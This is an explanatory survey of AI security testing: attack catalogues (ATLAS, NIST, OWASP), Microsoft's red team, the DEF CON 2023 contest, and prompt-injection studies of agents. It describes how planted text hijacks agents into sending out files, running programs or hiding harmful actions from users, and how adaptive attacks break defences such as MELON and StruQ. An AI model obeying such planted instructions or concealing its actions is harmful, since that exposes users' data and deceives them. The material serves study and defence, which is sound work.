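The organisations feared different attacks from those that interested researchers. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Only two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose attacks on physical objects such as road signs. The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning worried people because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 users coordinated to teach it abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within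 24 hours.

Many analysts also assumed that widely used software for building models, such as TensorFlow, was already secure against these attacks. The sample left out start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, so other companies were probably no better prepared. The organisations' lack of concern was not entirely justified, because *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners, found that evasion and poisoning attacks occur in practice.

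### Red teams and open testing tools

Kumar and colleagues listed what security staff had for ordinary software but lacked for models, including a searchable catalogue of attacks, a register of known flaws, tests that run automatically when code changes, and red teams.

Kumar and colleagues credited Facebook with the first AI red team in industry and described the practice as unexplored elsewhere. However, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) dates Microsoft's AI red team to 2018. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, especially as Kumar is an author of both papers. The Microsoft team grew out of the company's existing red-teaming work and at first tested for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on classifiers.

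Companies could already run some existing attacks on their models with the free programs CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, in white-box or black-box tests. Kumar and colleagues wanted developers to build such programs into their routine checks and extend them to cover model stealing and attacks that recover private training data.

Language models needed different tools, because attackers write text instead of adjusting pixels. Microsoft's free program PyRIT takes a request that the model should refuse, rewrites it in many ways, sends each version to the model and scores the answers. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, testers can also use PyRIT to repeat an attack and estimate how often it works.

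### From the threat matrix to ATLAS

Security analysts already had ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on computer networks from the American non-profit MITRE. Kumar and colleagues proposed extending it to machine learning and asked researchers to register new attacks there. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 other organisations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the matrix followed the layout of ATT&CK so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. In spring 2021, according to MITRE, the partners released version 2.0 and renamed the matrix ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems).

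ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance or gaining access to the model, and a technique is a method of completing that stage. For example, an attacker may use prompt injection to get past a model's defences. An ATLAS case study describes one incident as a sequence of tactics and techniques.

Mikel Rodriguez, who directed AI research at MITRE, argued in an interview with MITRE that red teams need real incidents to work from, because anyone who tries to imagine every possible weakness will never get anywhere. But researchers and security testers were behind most of the early incidents. Of the eleven listed on the matrix's *Case Studies Page*, only three involved other attackers: the Tay episode, a flood of altered ransomware files on a virus-sharing platform, and a fraud in which a fake phone camera fed prepared video to a face-recognition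 system. Two others were exercises by Microsoft staff on Microsoft products. In another, a researcher got into the code repository of the face-recognition company Clearview AI because a configuration error let anyone register an account. That incident involved no machine-learning technique, and the page uses it to argue that ordinary security comes first.

### One incident, stage by stage

Proofpoint sells email filters to companies. Its software wrote scores into the header of each message it processed, and two researchers at the company Silent Break Security used them to evade the filter. They presented the attack at the DerbyCon conference in 2019, as Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports. The ATLAS record, which PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces, has five steps under four tactics:

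| Tactic | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Noticed that email headers contained the filter's scores |
| AI model access | Passed messages through the filter and collected their scores |
| AI attack staging | Trained a copy of the filter on the messages and scores |
| AI attack staging | Searched the copy for words that raised or lowered the score |
| Impact | Wrote messages to which the real filter gave good scores |

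The ideas were familiar, since Graham-Cumming had trained a second filter on feedback in 2004 and Biggio and colleagues had attacked PDF detectors through a substitute model in 2013. The record helps defenders because it divides the attack into stages, and they can try to block any of them. For example, if outsiders cannot see the scores, they cannot train an accurate copy of the model, and the later stages fail.

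Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends much the same. Outsiders could obtain the headers when a customer's mail server returned messages addressed to people who did not exist, so Proofpoint told customers to reject such messages earlier. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers.

But Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity at only 3.7 out of 10. The researchers had copied an intermediate score that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the engine that produced it did not look for malware. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted to each recipient in real time. The company had an interest in playing down the flaw, but its objection, like the one about road signs, was that an attack on one component may fail against the whole system. An analyst who read only the case study would learn that the researchers bypassed the live filter,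 but not these qualifications, and would overestimate the danger to a customer with both engines.

### Additions for language models and agents

By September 2025 ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). That month's release added techniques that MITRE and the security company Zenity had developed for attacks on AI agents. In one, the attacker plants text in an agent's memory to affect its later work. In another, the attacker gets an agent to send out confidential data with one of its own tools, such as email. MITRE also broadened an older entry about compromised plug-ins to cover any tool an agent can use.

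The same release gave each technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a hostile attacker has used it in an actual incident. These levels help with the weakness of the early case studies, because an analyst with little time can start with the techniques attackers have already used.

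The ATLAS catalogue kept growing. The November 2025 version had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained* by the security company Vectra AI. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though the 170 may include sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and publishes quick analyses of new incidents. MITRE has also begun writing code that companies can use to simulate attacks on their own systems, starting with prompt injection against an internal chatbot.

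In February 2026 MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers relied on repeatedly. If several attacks depend on one technique, blocking it stops all of them. Such comparisons need a common vocabulary, because a step described in different words in two reports looks like two different problems.

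The two catalogues are also becoming less distinct. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describe an October release of ATT&CK that added AI-related techniques to the general catalogue, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

### NIST's taxonomy and the categories of 2006

ATLAS follows an attack from stage to stage. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose latest edition dates from March 2025, instead sorts attacks by type, much as Barreno and colleagues did in 2006. The older categories have survived, with additions:

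| Property in 2006 | Nearest equivalent in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Influence: the attacker changes the training data or leaves training alone | The stage of the model's life, with poisoning in training and evasion in deployment; tampering with models or data from suppliers is a further category |
| Specificity: one chosen input or a broad class | A distinction within poisoning, between attacks on particular inputs and attacks on overall performance |
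| Violation: integrity or availability | The attacker's goal, which may also be to compromise privacy or enable misuse |

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes fits easily into both the 2006 scheme and NIST's, and NIST calls this kind of attack availability poisoning. Extracting personal details from a model's training data doesn't clearly fit the 2006 scheme, because the model may go on classifying correctly for everyone else. NIST classifies this as a privacy compromise, a goal that Biggio, Fumera and Roli had already added to the 2006 scheme in their own procedure.

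Jailbreaks required a larger change to the NIST taxonomy because their damage comes from what the model then writes, though they could also be described as integrity attacks. The taxonomy therefore separates generative models from models that classify or predict, and adds misuse as a category of attack on generative models.

NIST's document sets out terms and known defences. It has no pass mark, and companies have no legal duty to follow it.

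### The OWASP list, the UK code and the ETSI standard

Developers who want something shorter often turn to OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common flaws in web software. Its Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, which has no legal force, ranks weaknesses in products built on language models. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. To counter prompt injection, OWASP recommends regular attack simulations in which testers treat the model as an untrusted user. To test an assistant that reads email, for example, they would hide an instruction in a message and check what the assistant could do if it followed it.

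The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in 2025, covers AI systems from design to disposal. Developers who follow it must test their models and systems before releasing them, and organisations that deploy a system must test it before use. The code recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It does not prescribe particular attacks or an acceptable failure rate, so two companies could run very different tests and both comply.

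The code is voluntary. Later that year ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical standard on it, which gives companies outside Britain the same requirements to work from. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not by itself have the legal effect of the harmonised standards planned under the EU AI Act. If a bank required its chatbot supplier to meet the ETSI standard, for example, the supplier would have to get the chatbot tested, but the two would still have to agree on how thorough the testing should be.

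### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation by the system tested, the person the testers imitated, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the harm. They use terms from ATT&CK and ATLAS whenever possible.

They advise testers to start with the harm and work backwards. The same language model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping with creative writing, so the records product deserves more attention. Which attacks are worth testing also depends on the model's abilities. A small model that cannot read an encoded message cannot obey a malicious instruction hidden in one, so testing it that way would waste time.

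Simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks also typically need access that most commercial products do not give outsiders. One model that accepted both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers put such requests inside an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of web pages that had evaded a phishing detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or stretched company logos.

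Some of the flaws had little to do with AI. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so a specially made file could give an attacker access to internal resources. A team that tested only the model would have missed this flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

The Microsoft team also increasingly tested for harm that involves no attacker. In one operation, its members posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning gender, repeated each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. ATLAS was little help with these tests. The only ATLAS technique recorded for the gender test is access to the model through its ordinary interface, which every user has.

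Bullwinkel and colleagues found automation useful for covering more attacks, but still relied on people to judge answers about subjects such as medicine or weapons. Microsoft's red team finds weaknesses, and separate product teams decide how to fix them. Microsoft repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times for its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect the cycle ever to produce a completely secure model. They aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

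### Known attacks and box-ticking

A catalogue contains only attacks that someone has already found and reported. An entry such as "LLM Prompt Injection" also does not describe how to adapt the attack to a particular defence, which was the hard part when Tramèr and colleagues retested image defences. A company that tries each listed technique once and records no failures has therefore learned little about its system's security.

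The categories can also be wrong for the system under test. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and ask other teams to take only the useful parts of theirs. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) report but reject the related view that AI differs so much from ordinary software that the rules of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing fast.

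Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the target system or agreeing on rules before the test. Each group therefore left out part of what a real attacker might do. A shared catalogue shows both groups these gaps, though it does not give either group the other's skills.

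The consultancy Thoughtworks writes in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that its staff have seen teams overlook risks or treat them as a formality because they lacked common terms. That is plausible for a team that has never considered prompt injection, but a team that already has a list of techniques and a deadline can treat the list as a formality too. The common terms seem well worth having, but the number of techniques tested is a poor measure of security.

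Ticking off a catalogue entry is most misleading when nobody knows how to repair the flaw. Engineers can often fix ordinary software flaws with a small code change, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems, including adversarial examples, have no known fix. They propose recording such a weakness as a permanent class and each attack as a separate flaw within it. A company could then report that it had blocked one prompt injection against its email assistant while leaving the general entry for prompt injection open.

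## Red-teaming language models, from DEF CON 2023 to tests of agents

A program can count an image classifier's errors, because every photograph has one correct label. Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer. Thousands of poems would satisfy a request for a birthday poem, and people disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock. The tester therefore needs a person or a second model to judge whether an answer is a failure, which often means harmful content rather than a mistake.

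Attackers also have far more inputs to choose from than in tests on images. Those tests limited the change to each pixel to ε, but someone typing a request to a chatbot isn't altering an original, so there is no change to measure. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible messages of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but the rest include requests in other languages, requests disguised as fiction and requests split into harmless-looking parts. Gradients help less than they do with images, because text changes a whole word at a time and, as Nasr and colleagues note, a small change in wording can alter the answer unpredictably.

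Two AI developers published early red-teaming exercises in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowd workers to talk the company's models into harmful answers. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Red-teaming has used both people and programs ever since. In both 2022 exercises, the developer chose the testers and decided what to publish.

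### A public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, the organisations AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence invited visitors at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, to attack eight language models. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Microsoft also took part, and CyberScoop counts it as a ninth developer. The White House supported the event. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, calls it the first public red-teaming assessment of such models.

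Contestants attacked with words instead of code (Michigan Public, 2023), so they needed no technical training. They had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. When contestants believed a conversation had met a task's goal, they submitted it for grading and earned points if it was accepted. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that the winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted. The top three each received a graphics card worth $4,500.

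The tasks ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to claim that it was human. In one, the model played a system administrator, and the contestant had to talk it into granting administrator rights. The table combines the number of conversations in the slides with the success rates that ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* takes from the organisers' 2024 report:

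| Task: get the model to | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | over half |
| Grant administrator rights | 1,378 | over half |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
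| Call some group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages cover only the conversations that contestants chose to submit, not the attempts they abandoned, so the 76% doesn't mean that chatbots got three quarters of their sums wrong. The 2,244 contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384, of which the graders accepted 2,702. That is 42% of submissions but only about 15% of conversations. The slides give the share of submissions accepted as 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals.

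Contestants' most reliable method was to ask a question that contained a false claim, which the model often accepted and elaborated on. One asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's largest iron producer, which it is not, and the chatbot replied with details of the country's iron ore. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. ITPro Today also mentions Anthropic research, published around the time of the 2024 report, which found that models able to handle long conversations had become vulnerable to a new kind of jailbreak that exploits a conversation's length.

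OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary by the organisers, who found that successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary use. An innocent user who confidently states a mistaken belief may therefore get the same false confirmation as a contestant. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. The models did not make hostile users more extreme, but they usually matched the tone of the question.

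The data did not identify the developer behind each answer, so a security tester could not use it to tell which model failed. The models were also hard to compare because some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with additional filters. The time limit restricted the testing too. If each participant used one full session, they spent about 1,870 hours in total, or roughly 11 hours for each combination of model and task, and a determined attacker could spend longer on a single goal.

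Crouse (2023) reports in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared the results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. The organisers' 2024 report suggests that developers use the conversations as a benchmark, for example to measure how often a model refuses. Outsiders can't easily check whether the developers fixed the problems the contestants found, because the conversations aren't labelled with the developer's name.

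### Whether prompting a chatbot is red-teaming

In computer security, a red team imitates an attacker trying to break into a particular system. CSET reports that some experts consider what the DEF CON contestants did closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits to see where it fails. Some of the contest's organisers acknowledged that they had used the term "red-teaming" ambiguously.

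The credit card task had an adversary, since a thief would want the number and the owner would want to protect it, but the mathematics task did not, because nobody profits from tricking their own chatbot into a wrong sum. Tests for stereotypes are similar to the mathematics task. They can reveal serious faults, but the person most likely to run into one is an ordinary user who was not trying to cause it.

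CSET also objects that defining red-teaming as typing prompts leaves out the theft of a model, the poisoning of its training data and every AI system that does not take text. By then Google's red team was already testing for theft and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and NVIDIA's covered the whole development process. One company's "red-teamed" model may therefore have been tested far less thoroughly than another's. This mattered in practice once governments adopted the term, as the US did in an executive order of October 2023, because a company could meet a vaguely worded requirement with a few afternoons of prompting.

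Sinha and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of red team, reply that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of the security practice. Attackers do use prompts, and someone who hides instructions in a web page to make an agent send out its user's files is attacking a system in the ordinary sense. On this view, AI red teams should keep the habits of security testers, such as agreeing on a threat model before they start, and add skills that security testers lack. This seems right for prompt injection and for jailbreaks that seek dangerous information. It fits tests for arithmetic errors poorly, and those could just as well be called quality tests.

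Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model so that the scores are comparable, whereas a red team looks for failures that no existing question covers. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), DEF CON's second contest, in 2024, was less flashy and more procedural than the first, and it simulated a realistic evaluation of a language model. A winner of that contest writes in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the goal was now to find major flaws in the model instead of single jailbreaks.

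### Hijacking an agent

An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's because the agent acts on what it reads. It receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any emails or web pages it opens as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. In January 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested what an attacker can do with this weakness.

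The testers used AgentDojo, a free test program from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel agency, a chat service and a bank. In each scenario, the agent is doing an ordinary task for its user when it comes across instructions that an attacker has planted. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

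The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded against the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI's staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so that the result would not depend on tricks that worked only once. The best new attack succeeded against the same model in 81% of cases.

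The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they were not designed for. An attacker may therefore need detailed knowledge of the model but not of the company using it.

CAISI also added more serious goals for the attacker, such as getting the agent to run a program from an unknown website, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or write a personal phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. The agent often complied. Across five goals, from a harmless email to a ransom demand, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates differed widely. The rate for each goal is more useful to a company than the average, because a rare theft of a user's files can do more harm than a hundred harmless emails. Running a malicious program was among the goals with both a high success rate and serious consequences.

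### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The jump from 11% to 81% resembles what happened to image defences when Carlini, Tramèr and others retested them with adaptive attacks. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had done that earlier work, showed that many developers of language-model defences had tested them only on a fixed list of old attacks. Others had run a general attack program without adapting it to their defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of testing for images a decade earlier.

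They chose 12 defences of four kinds. The first kind adds instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text with special symbols to separate it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text so that the model still follows the request. The second kind trains the model on examples of attacks, and the third places a filter before or after the model. The fourth relies on a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a hidden key and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key.

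All the attacks repeated the same steps. They proposed a text, scored the result, kept the most promising candidates and used them to write better ones. Gradient attacks calculated which changes to try. In reinforcement learning, the attacking model earned a reward whenever a text got closer to the goal, so it improved with training. In search attacks, a language model rewrote earlier attempts based on their results. The fourth method was a contest among human attackers.

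The search attack and AgentDojo's fixed attack can be compared directly. The table gives their success rates on 80 scenarios, with the defences protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed with the defence in place:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
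|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so testing with that attack on that model would have given any defence a perfect score, including one that did nothing. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. A bank might accept that for large transfers, but few people would keep an assistant that failed at most of its work.

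Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had reportedly succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, and StruQ, another training method. Against StruQ, it mostly worked by imitating the messages that a developer uses to instruct a model. Training against a fixed set of weak attacks gave little protection, as it had with images.

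The defence MELON was easier to break once the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to the text rather than to the user. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this design. When the attacker did know it, the attack found instructions that applied only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

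Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. Their search attack still took little effort, using at most 800 queries per scenario and typically 13 against an undefended Gemini. Criminals are probably less likely to use the reinforcement learning attack, which involves retraining a model.

The scoring also needed checking. During the tests on StruQ, the attacking model got high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it but proved nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the attacks by hand. An attacker can also fool the filters that judge harmful content, because they are models themselves.

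Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent makes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an attack on such an agent must fail because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. But the agent can do only tasks it can plan without seeing that text. For instance, it could send a fixed reply to every new message but couldn't follow instructions contained in a message.

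### People against programs

A simple program can find adversarial examples for image models far better than any person could, but so far this has not been true for language models. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and the more than 500 people who entered beat all 40 challenges.

People and the search attack both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company with a small security team might therefore learn about as much from a program as from one good tester, and more from a crowd than from either.

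Contest results are also a poor way to compare defences. Contestants succeeded in 43.7% of their submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% without it. On Grok 4, a model from xAI, the rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7% with Spotlighting. The same defence is unlikely to help attackers this much on one model and hinder them this much on another. The differences probably arose because contestants of different skill made different numbers of attempts on each challenge.

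### A contest with 271,588 attempts

Gray Swan has run larger contests. It reported that in one, held with UK AISI in 2025, contestants broke every model many times on every type of task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, which ran for three weeks near the end of 2025 and had 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

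The contest had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without telling the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to look further. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer concealed it.

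Every model failed at least some of the time:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | not stated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 got similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all models, the correlation between capability and resistance to attack was weak and could easily have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's capability. The study's final figures leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

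The authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were in the contest. But contestants saw the models under random names, so they could not have favoured one developer, and most models had about the same number of attackers.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker has to guess both. However, an attack counted only if the agent's answer hid it from the user, and a real thief may not care whether the user notices afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official failure rate, and most of the difference came from answers that revealed the action. The official rates therefore understate the danger from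 an attacker who needs only a few seconds before the user notices.

After the contest, the organisers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus. Attackers who can break the strongest model may therefore need little extra effort to break the weaker ones. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Other common methods included imitating the model's own reasoning and threatening it with penalties.

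According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the agency helped to analyse the contest because models increasingly withstand known attacks, so a fixed test no longer distinguishes between them. Developers received the attacks on their own models, and CAISI and UK AISI received all the data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, as well as a public contest with prizes for hijacking agents already in commercial use.

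Repeating the contest matters because its results quickly become outdated. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the original contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is progress against known attacks, but none of them were written for Gemini 3 Pro, and CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown that tailoring attacks to a model can make a large difference.

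### A 1% success rate after 200 attempts

A failure rate of 0.5% looks reassuring next to the 90% and more that Nasr and colleagues reported, but the two numbers measure different things. The contest counted successes per attempt. The search attack counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries succeeded. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

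1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 200, that is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The attacker passes the halfway mark after 69 attempts. Other rates from the contest give:

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | almost 100% |

Making two hundred attempts takes little effort when each one is an email. An attacker can also practise on a private account with the same assistant and send the victim only the version that worked, so the victim's company sees none of the failed attempts.

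The formula relies on two assumptions that are not quite true. It treats every attempt as having the same chance of success, and it treats attempts as independent, which means that a failed attempt gives no information about the next one. Suppose an attack on a model always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The model's average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker in one of those 99 scenarios would fail every time, whether they tried 200 times or 2,000.

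Real models lie between these extremes. CAISI repeated each attack on its five goals 25 times and counted a success if any attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, success would have been practically certain. The measured average rose only to 80%, so some combinations of task and attack must have failed almost every time. The contest results for Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar pattern. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and attempts were spread evenly, they should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13.

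The formula can also underestimate the risk. CAISI repeated identical attacks, whereas a person who fails changes something and tries again, so the chance of success may grow with practice. For a company with many users, dependence between attempts doesn't reduce the expected number of successful attacks. If an attacker sends a planted message to 200 assistants and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is two, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence changes only how the successes are distributed, for instance whether two assistants obey every time or all 200 obey once in 100 times.

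Developers can reduce the number of attempts by blocking accounts that keep failing, but this does not stop an attacker who uses many accounts or sends emails from outside. Dziemian and colleagues therefore want protection built into the system around the model, so that security does not depend entirely on the model's refusal. The Federal Register (2026) describes organisations that already apply the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that can read email but not send it cannot forward a contract, even if it obeys a planted instruction to try.

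## The UK AI Security Institute: a government that tests models, 2023 to 2026

The British red-teamers who helped CAISI hijack Claude 3.5 Sonnet work for a government body that tests models full time. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it in November 2023 at the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and within a few months it had two dozen researchers. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff.

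The government argued in the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it effectively. State testers can also use information that companies and academics lack, which the AI Security Institute considers especially useful for judging national security risks. For example, someone who has read secret files on weapons can better judge whether a chatbot's answer would help to build one.

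The AI Security Institute cannot require anyone to hand over a model. Developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements, The Indian Express reports. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and it attributed developers' cooperation to the quality of its tests. Developers presumably also value free expert testing and the government's goodwill.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change seems to have been mainly one of emphasis, although the new name suggested a narrower interest in attacks and crime. The founding document had already included both safety and security, and later entries in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* still cover how chatbots inform voters and whether models flatter their users or would sabotage safety research.

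### Safeguards and capabilities

In a safeguard test, the institute's red-teamers pose as users who want forbidden help, for example with a biological weapon, and look for jailbreaks. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they measure what a model could do without safeguards, so they often switch some of them off. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs both results, because a jailbreak does limited harm if the model can't help much with a weapon, but if it can, the risk depends largely on how long the safeguards would withstand attack.

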